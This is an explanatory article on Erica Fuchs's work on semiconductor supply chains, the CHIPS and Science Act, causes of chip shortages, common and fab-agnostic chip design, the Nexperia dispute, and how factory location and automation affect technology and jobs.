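# Erica Fuchs on semiconductors, supply chains and the CHIPS and Science Act

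## Erica Fuchs, the CHIPS Act and the case for technology assessment

Erica Fuchs is a professor of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. She studies how new technologies move from the laboratory into production, where firms choose to make them, and what governments should do about it. Much of her research draws on data from factories. In one study, she and her colleagues used such data to show that, contrary to earlier predictions, the battery, motor and electronics of an electric car take more labour to build than an engine and transmission. From 2022 to 2023 she directed the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA), a one-year pilot funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF).

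She now runs Carnegie Mellon's Critical Technology Initiative. According to the World Economic Forum's *Erica Fuchs*, a profile online in 2026, she also sits on a National Academies committee for the Department of War and on an advisory council of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. An older biography, the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's *Erica Fuchs*, also lists a seat on the board of the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research and prototyping body, but the newer profile does not.

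Fuchs's advice on semiconductors centres on the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which funds chip factories and research. She gave some of that advice alone, in testimony and a policy paper. Other advice comes from papers with co-authors and from the NNCTA, where other scholars did most of the analysis.

### Chips, fabs and nodes

A chip begins as a design. A fab, or chip factory, builds the design's transistors and wiring onto a silicon wafer. Other plants then cut the wafer into pieces, test them and package the good ones so they can connect to a device. One company may do all of this, but many do not. A House Science Committee briefing (2023) describes "fabless" firms, which design chips in-house and pay another company to make them.

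A process node is a generation of chip-manufacturing technology, and newer nodes pack more transistors into the same area. The newest node in volume production is the leading edge, which supplies AI processors and phones. Mature nodes are older generations, still in wide use for cars, medical devices, aircraft and weapons. (The Department of Commerce, in the CHIPS Program Office's *Vision for Success* (2023), puts a "current-generation" category between the two.)

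Leading-edge and mature fabs are different businesses. A leading-edge fab costs so much that few companies attempt one. Samsung estimates that its CHIPS-funded projects in Texas will cost $37 billion. The owner recovers that money from customers who order in large volumes and pay well for speed. A mature fab usually runs on equipment that its owner paid for years ago, and its chips sell cheaply. Fuchs (2022) adds in *Building the Analytic Capacity to Support Critical Technology Strategy* that makers of cars and defence systems often prefer the older nodes, because their chips must survive heat and vibration and the older processes are more reliable. These buyers account for a small share of the market and bring chipmakers lower profits than phone and computer makers do, so they have less bargaining power when chips run short.

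American firms lead in chip design and in much of the equipment that fabs use. But the US share of world fabrication capacity fell from around 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), while Taiwan and South Korea gained much of the new capacity.

### What Congress paid for, and what it left open

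Published figures for the size of the CHIPS Act range from $52.7 billion to $79 billion because they count different things. Congress gave the Department of Commerce a $50 billion fund, with $39 billion for subsidies to build, expand or modernise factories and $11 billion for research. The Belfer Center's *Delivering on the Promise of CHIPS and Science* (2024) assigns the research money to the NSTC and a programme on advanced packaging. Another $2 billion for research at the Department of Defense, $500 million for the State Department and $200 million for training through NSF bring the appropriation to $52.7 billion. The usual figure of about $13 billion for research is Commerce's $11 billion plus the Defense and training money.

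None of this includes the investment tax credit, which originally repaid 25% of a company's capital spending on chip plants. In 2022, budget analysts expected the credit to cost about $24 billion over ten years. Adding that to the appropriation gives around $76 billion, and the $1.5 billion that the same part of the law provided for wireless networks brings the total close to $79 billion. These totals probably understate the cost today, since Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025. As the law stood in July 2026, the credit was open only to projects that begin construction before December 31, 2026, and fiscal year 2026 was the last with new subsidy money.

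Congress set many goals for this money. It told the Secretary of Commerce to favour applicants who would close gaps in domestic supply across a range of nodes, and those who would secure chips for national security, manufacturing, critical infrastructure and technological leadership. The 2021 defence act that first authorised the subsidies also listed economic competitiveness and allowed spending on the workforce. In an executive order, President Biden then added private investment, regional manufacturing clusters and links to underserved communities.

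These aims can conflict. A dollar for a fab that makes AI processors doesn't help a carmaker waiting for a cheap mature-node controller. Yet Congress left the division of the subsidy largely to the Commerce Department, apart from a $2 billion reserve for mature nodes and a $6 billion ceiling on loans. Mike Schmidt, the first employee of the CHIPS office, told the interview series Statecraft that the office began in September 2022 with "no people, no processes, no strategy". According to GAO, Commerce had to set up the office, consult stakeholders, write a strategy and review applications. Commerce made its first award in September 2024.

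Fuchs wrote in the month after the Act passed that, without technical and analytic expertise, the government could all too easily give money to the semiconductor industry and leave its structural faults unfixed.

### Three steps toward a resilient economy

She had already laid out an alternative. On March 22, 2022, Fuchs testified before the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing on supply chains, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Fuchs gives testimony before Senate Banking Committee* (2022) summarises her three steps:

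1. Know where the country stands, through timely data on global capabilities in selected technologies and supply chains.
2. Create the supply chains of tomorrow instead of repairing yesterday's. Batteries without cobalt would end a dependence on Congolese mines and Chinese refineries, and common design platforms, which are chip architectures that several buyers share, would make it cheaper to move production between fabs.
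3. Rebuild the manufacturing base, chiefly through investment in infrastructure for transport, energy, communications and data.

The emphasis on infrastructure is unusual in a debate about chips. Fuchs and her colleagues studied companies that switched to medical products during the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that many of those that succeeded had experience in construction, waste management, or water and oil infrastructure. This pattern is suggestive, but it is weak evidence for a national building programme.

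Her case for better knowledge is more developed and has two parts. The first concerns how government is organised. Each department has its own mission, such as defence, health or commerce, and Fuchs argues that every department could fulfil its mission perfectly while the nation as a whole does worse than it might. Fuchs's *Analytics to Inform Critical Technology Strategy*, a set of slides from December 2024, gives an example. When the government places priority-rated contracts, suppliers must fill its orders ahead of other customers'. The department that placed the order gets its goods, but American firms then lose market share in Europe, and European allies come to rely more on China.

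Lists of important technologies do not solve this problem. Federal bodies have drawn up such lists since around 1990, when Congress defined critical technologies as those essential to long-term national security or economic prosperity. Fuchs would widen the definition to cover social well-being, including health, and access to ordinary products, since the country ran short of masks in 2020 for lack of elastic ear loops. Even with a better definition, she says, putting "energy storage" on a list is a long way from deciding to fund cobalt-free batteries. A policymaker needs to know whether production has to be at home or can be in an allied country, whether a foreign-owned plant is good enough, and whether a design change would make the plant unnecessary. In 2022 Fuchs knew of no research, including her own, that measured trade-offs across a broad range of national goals.

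### The mask makers nobody had counted

The other part of her case concerns data. The Economic Census surveys all domestic businesses every five years, so when the pandemic began, the latest full count of manufacturers was from 2017. Officials followed the standard crisis handbook and called in the five largest mask producers.

Nikhil Kalathil, a student of Fuchs's, used automated text analysis to collect listings from small manufacturers advertising on a public business-to-business website that they could make masks. Within two weeks the team had found substantial capacity that the government did not know about. In an interview for Issues in Science and Technology's *Turning a Policy Idea into a Pilot Project*, Fuchs put the true capacity at almost twice the official estimate. With the firms' names, the researchers could also ask the manufacturers what was holding them back. The answers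 included the cost of certification by the Food and Drug Administration, poor-quality machinery, and the difficulty of selling to hospitals.

The example is a good one, but Fuchs's own 2022 paper shows that it is more limited than the short version suggests. The team began collecting data only in May 2020, too late to affect the worst of the shortage. Many of the "manufacturers" in the first list turned out to be distributors, and others had no mask plant in the United States. Correcting the list took many weeks, and surveying the firms took weeks more. If the doubled estimate rests on the first list, it deserves some caution. The method also would not help with every shortage. One ingredient of COVID-19 tests initially had only two producers in the world, so text analysis could not have found others.

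Officials then asked the team to repeat the exercise for chips, because they suspected that semiconductor firms were hiding their true capacity. The team's engineers replied that this was the wrong question. Manufacturers had tailored each chip to a single production line, so spare capacity on another line would not have helped. Fuchs concludes from this that data scientists and economists need to work with engineers.

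Fuchs largely agrees that supply-chain data are expensive to collect, so she proposes that government regularly track only a small set of products whose value to security, health or the economy justifies it, and review the choice from time to time. For everything else, she says, it should keep the ability to assemble data quickly in a crisis. Companies also guard their data, but she expects them to answer a survey if doing so may bring them government support, and she suggests partnerships that can act as a neutral party between industry and the state.

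Selective tracking avoids much of the expense, but somebody must first work out which products matter enough, which requires the kind of valuation across missions that did not exist in 2022. The reply on secrecy is less convincing for chips. A small face-mask maker in 2020 wanted to be found, whereas a chipmaker may do better during a shortage by keeping its spare capacity secret, and it is not clear what a voluntary survey would offer it in return for disclosure.

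### An assessment body on the DARPA model

Fuchs proposes a small federal programme for critical technology assessment, by which she means analysis of where a country stands in an important technology and how each policy would advance or set back the country's various goals. Under the procedure in her 2022 paper, programme managers on loan from universities, industry or government laboratories look for a problem that involves more than one department. They publicise it and choose one or more teams that combine engineering, data analysis and social science. Contracts mostly last one to two years, and interested agencies contribute money and staff. At the end, the relevant department heads must state publicly what they will do about the findings, a requirement that responds to a long history of technology reports that nobody acted on.

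The formal programme would start at $15 million a year and reach $50 million, about an eighth of one per cent of the factory subsidies, by its tenth year. In the Federal News Network's *A call for disruptive change in how the government assesses technology*, Fuchs presents the new entity as a way to get the most from limited resources. She would keep it out of any department with a single mission, and says it could sit in the White House science office, the Department of Commerce or NSF's new directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships.

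The budget of $50 million matches that of the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory office of Congress, when it closed in 1995. Fuchs says the office closed because it had come to seem biased toward one party. She hopes to avoid the same end by combining a neutral core budget with money from many agencies, and by having analysts set out the trade-offs while elected officials make the choices. These safeguards may not be enough, because any attempt to weigh jobs and equity against security involves judgements that a hostile Congress could attack.

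After Fuchs testified to a House science subcommittee, the House added a provision for such a programme to its version of the innovation bill, but the provision was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. The final Act did require the White House to produce a national technology strategy. It also required NSF's new directorate to name up to five national challenges and up to ten key technologies, and to evaluate how the technologies might help with the challenges. "No one really knows how to do that," Fuchs told *Issues in Science and Technology*. Erwin Gianchandani, who leads the directorate, suggested that she apply for funding to find out. She had four weeks to prepare the ten-page application, which named 22 investigators at 13 universities. The funds arrived four weeks after she submitted it.

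The NNCTA began this way. NSF provided nearly $4 million, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for workshops that brought in industry and government. The network's members came from fields as far apart as sociology and materials science, and Fuchs estimates that 80% of them had never met. They tested their methods in five areas: global competitiveness, artificial intelligence, semiconductors, pharmaceuticals, and energy storage with critical materials.

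The work on batteries shows how assessment can add specific findings and remedies to a list. Elsa Olivetti of MIT and Kate Whitefoot of Carnegie Mellon led simulations of lithium and cobalt shortages in 2030. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's *Securing America's Future* (2023) reports that a serious disruption could leave nearly a million American households unable to buy a new vehicle and cost consumers about $24 billion, similar to the effect of the recent chip shortage. Wider use of cobalt-free batteries and new sources of lithium would avoid most of the damage. The teams had only about six months for their demonstrations.

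However, the pilot did not demonstrate everything that Fuchs had promised. The report's summaries of the five areas list scientific competitiveness, productivity, jobs and health among the kinds of importance that the researchers measured. None of the summaries lists national security, although weighing security against other goals is central to the argument for a new body. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment also found that data on the world's production capabilities mostly do not exist, and that few people have the mix of skills a programme manager would need. In its chapter on what form a permanent body might take, the network concedes that the analytical tools still lack a clear definition.

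The report still recommended a permanent entity. Like DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, it would give talented managers short terms and wide discretion, but it would avoid high-risk analysis. Fuchs took the recommendation to the National Science Board, which governs NSF, on December 5, 2024. The Federal Register (2024) lists her on a panel that day about building institutions. In her slides, she again called for a rapid assessment function to serve Congress and the executive branch.

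### What became of the proposal

NSF did fund a successor of sorts to the NNCTA, a programme called Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes (APTO), which it launched in the summer of 2023. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Professor Leads National Effort to Inform U.S. Technology Strategy* (2023) credits the network with laying APTO's foundations. NSF later chose five awardees, who may receive up to $51.4 million over five years. Two of them, Northwestern University and the University of Chicago, employ scholars who had worked in the network.

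APTO, however, is a research programme, and narrower than what Fuchs had in mind. Its teams build models to forecast how a technology's capabilities, production and use will develop, and how investment might change that development. NSF's description of the awards includes no staff who search for problems across departments and no requirement that agencies respond to results. NSF has archived the funding call, *Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes (APTO)*, but a researcher's project page, *APTO* (2025), shows one of the awards supporting new work from September 2025.

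NSF, which houses the programme, reorganised its management in the year to March 2026 and created committees for the president's science and technology priorities, according to FABBS's *National Science Board Convenes* (2026). Fuchs does not appear to have commented publicly on the reorganisation. As of December 2026, there is no sign that Congress or the administration has established the permanent body, although a small office inside a department could have gone unnoticed.

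Hassan Khan, who worked on the NNCTA's semiconductor study and has written with Fuchs on the future of computing, became the CHIPS office's director of economic security and strategic planning. He has since left the government, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS*.

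## Why chip shortages happen and how chip design could limit them

The car-chip shortage of 2021 began when carmakers cancelled chip orders after new vehicle sales nearly stopped in the spring of 2020. They kept little stock, to save money. Makers of consumer electronics took the freed capacity because people working from home wanted computers and other devices. Purchases of consumer technology from April to December 2020 were 17% higher than a year earlier, according to the Institute for Supply Management's *Global Chip Shortage Necessitates ‘Fundamental Rethinking’* (2021). Christopher Ford's chapter for the Hoover Institution, *An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers*, adds that Huawei and other Chinese companies were stockpiling chips because they expected more American sanctions.

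By the time car sales recovered in late 2020, chipmakers had promised their output to other customers. The average lead time for making a chip rose from twelve weeks to fifteen in January 2021 and seventeen by March. In February, a severe freeze in Texas caused power failures that shut down four fabs, and a month later a fire at the Japanese chipmaker Renesas reduced capacity further. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (Kanungo, Mubarik and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of the freeze at $286 million to $357 million for Samsung and about $100 million for NXP, and the cost of the fire at $171 million for Renesas. These losses were far smaller than the $210 billion in sales that carmakers worldwide lost in 2021, according to an estimate Christopher Ford cites.

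Chipmakers had little reason to build new mature-node fabs in response. As *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) explains, even a mature-node fab takes years to build and has to run near full capacity to repay its cost. Demand for these chips has always gone up and down, so many manufacturers expected it to fall again by the time a new fab opened.

### Why the missing chips had no substitutes

Fuchs and three co-authors, Abigail Berger, Hassan Khan and Andrew Schrank, think these events do not fully explain how bad the shortage became. In "A New Policy Toolbox for Semiconductor Supply Chains," published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2023, they also blame the structure of the industry, which has few influential firms, many of them in the same places, and divides production among specialists. Policymakers have paid most attention to geography, but Fuchs and her co-authors put more weight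 on the lack of substitutes.

Designers tailor chips to one fab or production line, as Fuchs's engineers had told officials, because the industry values performance above everything else. The problem is worst for safety-critical robust chips, which are used in cars, industrial machinery and weapons. Their requirements are so tight that designers also tune each chip to its particular use, which results in a wide variety of chips that can rarely replace one another. A buyer who runs out of one cannot easily switch to another chip or have another fab make the same one. An alternative may need lengthy revalidation, and production takes three months or more even when a fab has room. Chips for weapons programmes can also have higher defect rates, because a small run of a bespoke chip gives the fab little chance to learn from its mistakes.

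Fuchs thinks the buyers of these chips have too little bargaining power to demand something better. They make up less than 25% of the market, and their needs vary. Christopher Ford, by contrast, counts General Motors with Apple among the customers with great influence over chip suppliers. But in his account of 2021, chipmakers served electronics firms while car plants waited, which fits Fuchs's view better.

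### Two ways to design for substitution

One remedy is the common design platform, a shared chip architecture that Fuchs recommended to the Senate in 2022. She asked the government to fund platforms that leave room for differences between defence and commercial users. According to the 2023 article, a government body, an independent third party or a public-private partnership could coordinate the work. Berger and colleagues suggest starting with defence, which is sensible because it has a single customer. They say defence agencies could require their contractors to use common designs, especially in sub-modules that share key technologies.

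Nobody can give carmakers that order, and they do not like to show competitors which chips are in their vehicles. The article proposes a trusted third party through which companies could pool these parts lists and find designs they already have in common. The authors expect this knowledge to give chip buyers more market power as well.

The other remedy is fab-agnostic design, which means designing a chip so that more than one fab can make it. Transistors behave differently from fab to fab, even at the same process node. A designer who wants a choice of fabs must therefore leave wider margins instead of exploiting one fab's strengths, and the chip may be slower or larger as a result. Berger and colleagues think many systems can tolerate this, because engineers already overdesign them to allow for ageing, variation in manufacture and future needs. A company could decide for itself whether a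 second fab is worth the loss in performance or size.

Even so, a carmaker would have to qualify the second fab's chips before using them, because a shared design does not prove that both fabs' chips will last ten years beside an engine. Berger and colleagues claim only that qualification would become cheaper and faster. The second fab would therefore help in a sudden shortage only if the buyer had already qualified its chips.

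The remedies also work better together. If every carmaker adopted one chip and a single fab made it, a fire there could stop the whole industry.

A model by Kanungo and colleagues gives some support to both ideas. It represents a firm that sells processors with 4, 8 or 16 cores. The firm chooses its designs and orders before it knows supply and demand, which vary at random. Its profit is its revenue minus the costs of production, of converting chips from one use to another, and of failing to meet demand. When each chip could serve only one kind of demand, uncertainty reduced the firm's profit by more than three quarters.

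The researchers then let the firm sell a larger chip as a smaller one, for example by disabling some of its cores. In its present form, this flexibility recovered 20% of the losses from unstable demand and none of the losses from unstable supply. An optimised version recovered about twice as much of the demand losses and a little of the supply losses. Dispersion helped most with supply, nearly halving the losses. In most runs one random draw sets the shortfall for all the firm's orders, but under dispersion the model combines several draws, much as if the firm spread its production over separate sources.

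If these results carried over to cars, common platforms would mainly protect against swings in demand, and a choice of fabs would protect against fires and freezes. However, the model covers multi-core processors, which are easier to convert than brake controllers, and it measures the chipmaker's profit rather than the customer's lost output.

### What a second fab is worth

The benefit of a second source depends on which risks the two fabs share. Suppose, for illustration, that each fab has a 5% chance of a serious outage in any year. A buyer with one source would lose its supply in one year out of 20, on average. If the buyer has two sources and their outages are independent, the probability that both fail in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one year in 400.

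The two fabs could instead share a power grid that fails in 2% of years, stopping them both. If each fab's total risk is still 5%, its risk from other causes is about 3.1% in years when the grid works. The chance of losing both is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.031², or about 2.1%. That is more than eight times the chance for independent fabs, and nearly all of it comes from grid failures.

The four Texas fabs were in roughly this position in February 2021, so a design that could move from one to another would have been of little use then. In a published response to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, the 2023 article in Issues in Science and Technology, the director of an innovation programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) cites a stronger Texas grid as an example of the investment that resilience requires. Fuchs's testimony also emphasises infrastructure.

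### Objections to redesigning chips

One objection to a common platform is that it would tie a whole industry to a poor design. Berger and colleagues reply that commercial platforms could work like standards, with a consortium of users defining them so that several firms' chips were interchangeable. They add that long defence projects already lock in particular chips without any thought for resilience. The defence reply is persuasive, but the commercial one is less so because an industry can also get stuck with an old standard. Competition among suppliers of compatible chips would limit the damage, however.

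The authors do not measure how much a flexible design would reduce performance. Their point about overdesign is plausible, but some of the apparently wasted margin may be needed to keep a chip working at the end of a car's life. Only tests on particular chips could show whether it is.

The hardest problem may be getting companies to cooperate. The CSIS response calls the proposal a novel approach that should be pursued, but warns that even market segments with similar needs will require incentives, and that commercial and national rivalries will be difficult to reconcile. Chip suppliers could resist because they profit from vendor lock-in and temporary monopoly power, and the article lists reducing both among the proposal's benefits. Carmakers would pay for redesign and qualification now in return for protection in a shortage that might not come for years.

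Others doubt that government should be involved at all. *Short-Term Chip Shortages Don't Merit Government Intervention* (2021), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, appeared while politicians were pressing Taiwan to put carmakers' orders first. Christopher Ford likewise considers shortages and gluts normal in this industry and largely a matter for business. He writes that Ford F-150 pickup trucks would probably still have been delayed in 2021 by a lack of parts such as window-control chips, even if the United States had made all its own semiconductors.

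That example is a good argument against relying on domestic fabs but a weak one against redesign, because the trucks were waiting for a particular chip that nothing else could replace. Christopher Ford also supports public action against catastrophic disruption, including stockpiles and better information. Berger and colleagues consider stockpiling too limited to repair the supply chain. The main disagreement is over whether ordinary shortages do enough public harm to justify a government role. The 2023 article does not estimate what its remedies would cost or save.

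A rival remedy is to move car chips to newer nodes, where companies have been investing. In 2021 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, criticised carmakers for relying on chips with features of 45 to 90 nanometres and offered to make them as many 16-nanometre chips as they wanted. Ganssle ridiculed the idea in *The Easy Solution to the Automotive Chip Shortage*. The Federation of American Scientists argues that making commodity logic chips in leading-edge fabs would be prohibitively expensive, and that analog devices, which handle continuous signals such as voltages, would perform worse if made there. These objections don't fully apply to Gelsinger's offer, because 16 nanometres was already well behind the leading edge in 2021. But carmakers would still have had to redesign and requalify their chips, and if they have to do that anyway, they could ask for a design that more than one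 fab can make.

### Nexperia and the limits of interchangeable parts

In late 2025 a dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia tested the argument. The Dutch company, owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple, cheap components such as diodes and transistors. S&P Global (2025) estimated that it had only about 5% of the market for such car components by revenue, but a much larger share by number of chips. In September 2025 the Dutch government restricted Wingtech's control of Nexperia on national security grounds, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. One of these, an assembly and testing plant in Dongguan, had supplied about 70% of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

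Nexperia's parts are already almost as interchangeable as Fuchs and her co-authors want more complicated chips to be. S&P Global's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* describes them as standard components, much easier to replace than microcontrollers or chips designed for one application. Onsemi and Infineon make similar diodes, and Texas Instruments makes similar logic chips. If interchangeable parts prevent shortages, the disruption to Nexperia's supply should have done carmakers fairly little harm.

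Nexperia told customers on October 9 that it might be unable to meet its contracts. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Fight to Keep Going as Nexperia Chip Conflict Drags On* (2025) reported that just over two weeks later, the French parts maker Valeo had found replacements for much of its automotive range. Companies that already had a second source could turn to it, and S&P Global notes that large suppliers such as Bosch, Aumovio and Denso often keep two sources for high-volume parts.

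But many companies could not switch in time. The European carmakers' association, ACEA, warned that approving new suppliers and setting up production could take several months, while stocks would last a few weeks, according to electrive's *Automotive industry warns of production disruptions amid semiconductor crisis* (2025). Replacing one diode is simple, but a car can contain hundreds of Nexperia's components, and S&P Global identifies the amount of requalification and safety checking as the obstacle. Motor Finance Online reports ACEA's view that there were several other suppliers but they would need months to add capacity.

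Honda cut or suspended production at some North American plants in late October, and Nissan planned a week of reduced output at two Japanese plants from November 10. Toyota was unaffected, according to Chiang and Hsiao in *Nexperia chip disruption forces Honda and Nissan to cut production in Japan*. SemiMedia reports that Honda's North American plants began to recover in late November, after Nexperia's shipments started to resume. In December Honda announced further suspensions, this time in Japan, according to Gülen (2025) in *Honda suspends Japan production over Nexperia chip shortage*. For Honda at least, Nexperia's return seems to have mattered more than substitutes did.

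The dispute also shows how long a change of fab can take. Nexperia makes its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, and its Chinese arm had to find new sources after it was cut off from them. The Chinese arm says it began looking for alternative transistor wafers in the last quarter of 2025, brought in a new production platform with Chinese manufacturers at the end of March 2026, and reached early production in July and August. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) gives the company's figure of 330 days for the whole interruption. That is a long time for some of the simplest chips in a car, although the company also moved to larger wafers during the change.

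The Nexperia case supports a modest version of the argument. Standard parts let prepared companies switch within weeks, which would have been much harder with custom microcontrollers, but switching still required qualification and spare capacity elsewhere. The main bottleneck was a packaging plant. A chip that two fabs can make is still vulnerable if both send their wafers to the same place for assembly. The 2023 article does not discuss this risk.

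Carmakers have made some changes since 2021. DW reports that ACEA's head, Sigrid de Vries, says they have diversified their supply chains but that the risk "cannot be mitigated down to zero". Some risk is likely to remain simply because cars use so many chips. The average car has more than 1,700, according to *The Automotive Semiconductor Supply Chain is (Still) Vulnerable* (Cain, 2025), written for an American carmakers' group. One missing part can be enough to stop production, so a platform that covered most of the chips in a car would still leave production exposed to shortages of the rest.

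Volkswagen has taken a partial step toward common chip designs. In October 2026 the group selected NXP to supply microcontrollers for a new vehicle architecture, with the first car due in 2027, according to *Volkswagen selects NXP for SDV microcontrollers* (Vimal, 2026). An architecture that serves several models could reduce the variety of chips within the company. But it is narrower than a design that rival carmakers share, and it could make Volkswagen more dependent on NXP unless other firms can supply compatible parts.

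### When every fab is busy

The shortages of 2026 have a different cause and are a harder test for the proposal. In November Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said the company was "totally oversubscribed" because competitors had moved capacity away from basic components (Claims Journal, *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain*, 2026). He said demand from AI data centres and robotics was absorbing the capacity after years of low investment in mature technologies. Jean-Marc Chery, who runs STMicroelectronics, described the same shift at contract fabs and packaging firms, and said owning factories gave his company some protection.

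This is about what we would expect from Fuchs's point about bargaining power. Data centres pay more, so chipmakers serve them first. A fab-agnostic design lets a carmaker take its order to another fab, but that does not help if the other fab also puts data centres first. A common platform might help more, because carmakers that order the same chip could commit to larger volumes together.

Memory chips have also been scarce in 2026, even though they already have much of the interchangeability that Berger and colleagues want for car chips. Industry standards govern how most memory chips connect to other parts, and a computer maker can often buy equivalent products from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron. Memory ran short because demand outgrew what all the producers together could make. The article Fuchs co-wrote presents flexible design as a complement to manufacturing subsidies, and in a shortage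 like the one in memory, the extra capacity would matter more than the design. Fuchs does not appear to have commented publicly on the Nexperia dispute or the 2026 shortages.

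## What federal chip money should buy: factories, workers and research access

The CHIPS Act subsidises factories only if they are in the United States. Fuchs's reasons for caring where factories are go back to research she did years before the Act, on components that carry data as light.

### How moving a factory can change the technology

An optical transmitter needs a laser to produce light and a modulator to put data onto it. In the early 2000s the prevailing design kept the two as separate parts in one package. Some firms had developed an integrated design, with both on a single piece of semiconductor. Telecoms companies could use either design, but researchers expected integration to matter more later, when computers would need to send data between chips as light.

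After the telecoms bubble burst in late 2000, manufacturers had to cut costs, either by integrating parts or by moving production to a country with lower wages. Fuchs and Randolph Kirchain of MIT compared these options in *Design for Location?* (2010). They used data from 10 manufacturers on more than 150 production steps for each design, according to their extended abstract.

Their method, process-based cost modelling, builds up the cost of a product from its production steps. For each step, the researchers enter the time, labour, materials and equipment it takes, and its yield, the share of units that work. The model then calculates how many machines and workers a plant needs for a given output, and what each working unit costs. In an earlier draft, Fuchs and Kirchain's *Changing Paths* (2007), the yield for integrated devices was only 2.3%, so a plant had to start about 43 to get one it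 could sell.

Fuchs and Kirchain modeled the plant in both the United States and developing East Asia. A worker cost $15 an hour in the United States and $2.60 in Asia, and the Asian plant ran 360 days a year instead of 240. At 30,000 units a year, integration saved $92 a unit in the United States, while making the older design in Asia saved $193. A firm that moved and kept the old design would therefore spend about $100 less per unit than one that stayed and integrated.

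Firms could not easily move production abroad and also make the integrated device. The device needed design engineers on the production floor several times a day, and production engineers expected its yield to drop further if it were made abroad. One company sent a whole team of assembly workers to Asia for two weeks to teach their techniques, without success. The market was also too small to support two plants. Fuchs and Kirchain report that seven of the eight American manufacturers in their study moved production abroad and made the older design.

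In the draft, however, integration would still have saved $83 a unit at an Asian plant that matched American yields. Low wages only slightly reduced the incentive to integrate, so the main obstacle was the lack of experienced engineers and workers near the line. Fuchs and Kirchain acknowledge that this could change as skills spread. Their costs for making the laser and modulator in Asia were estimates based on differences between assembly plants.

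The two authors concluded that government may need to help keep manufacturing in the country long enough for firms to reach longer-term technical goals. But according to Carnegie Mellon University, Fuchs argued in a 2014 article in *Science* that the effect of offshoring depends on the technology and on the constraints firms face, and she warned against a one-size-fits-all manufacturing policy.

The cost argument fits mainstream chips less well. Taiwan and South Korea took the lead in manufacturing itself, rather than taking over an old design while a better one languished in America. Dan Kim, formerly chief economist of the CHIPS office, told Stratechery that the United States missed the rise of the foundry, a company that makes chips for many customers. He said these customers send engineers to TSMC's fabs to help improve its processes. This supports the broader point that people learn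 by working close to production, although here the learning happens in Taiwan.

For optical chips, the CHIPS office did roughly what the two authors had recommended. Infinera, a start-up with new integration technology when they included it in their study, won an award of up to $93 million in January 2025. Hassan Khan, Fuchs's co-author and later a CHIPS official, cites the indium phosphide chips that link AI data centres as a technology that needs fairly little investment but matters a great deal.

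### What automation does to factory jobs

New factories are also supposed to provide good jobs. In *Not all technological change is equal* (2021), Combemale, Whitefoot, Fuchs and a fourth co-author studied how technology changes the skills that factory operators need. They collected shop-floor data from four optoelectronics firms. The designs they studied accounted for 42% to 44% of world output of the device. They rated the skill required for each of 481 production steps on a US Department of Labor scale. On that scale, putting coins in a parking meter requires a dexterity level of 2, and assembling a small wristwatch requires a 6.

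Factories often automate and merge parts at the same time, so total employment figures don't show the effect of each change. Fuchs and her coauthors used a cost model to examine the changes separately. Automation mostly removed jobs in the middle of the skill range. Machines took over the simpler assembly work, while people still did the awkward alignments and took on new, easy jobs such as loading parts.

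Merging parts had the opposite effect. It cut the number of operators in the model factory from 228 to 160, but more of the remaining jobs needed medium skill. Some of the hardest assembly work disappeared because there were fewer parts to join. Simple tasks became part of longer steps, where a mistake could ruin more of the product.

Combemale and colleagues attribute both results to how easily a firm can split tasks among workers or machines. A job requires as much skill as its most demanding task. If tasks are easy to separate, a firm can automate some and leave low-skilled work behind, but if they are hard to separate, one worker must be able to do them all.

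The costs of the competing designs overlapped, so a firm might be able to choose the one with better jobs without becoming less competitive. But the results assume constant output and do not predict how many people the industry will employ.

To see whether the findings might apply to other chips, the authors compared labour's share of costs in their scenarios with its share in the American semiconductor industry. It was 44% in the least automated scenario, with separate parts, similar to the industry in 1986–87, and 18% in the most automated and integrated scenario, similar to 2006–09. These similarities make the model more believable, but they do not prove that skills changed in the same way. All four firms had already automated most of their wafer fabrication, so the findings on automation come from assembly and testing. They are probably a better guide to jobs in a packaging plant than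 in one of TSMC's fabs.

### Finding workers for new fabs

A team in the NNCTA, which Fuchs directed, looked at whether places that had won new fabs had people to staff them. The team, which included Khan and Christophe Combemale, used three federal surveys of households and employers to estimate the skills, wages and occupations in every American metropolitan area. They then compared these estimates with the skills a fab needs and counted workers in jobs with similar requirements.

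Columbus, Ohio, had too few workers with closely matching skills, but a company might fill the gap by recruiting from less similar occupations and training people. In Sherman-Denison, Texas, there might not be enough workers even with those occupations included. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment recommended that employers and policymakers check local skills before choosing a site and, where necessary, pay for training or relocation incentives. It also warned that a fab in an area with plenty of skilled workers could take them from existing factories.

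The fabs' progress has not matched the map. Intel delayed its fab near Columbus from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand, and said it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. Khan said in 2025 that Texas Instruments was moving ahead faster in Sherman because it had trained workers and was building copies of earlier fabs. These outcomes suggest that local skills are only one influence on whether a fab succeeds, and that a company can improve them. They do not refute the analysis, which was about the supply of workers and recommended training. Its count may also miss people who would commute to Sherman from the Dallas area. The network's researchers said they still needed to check their measure of similar skills against the job changes people actually make.

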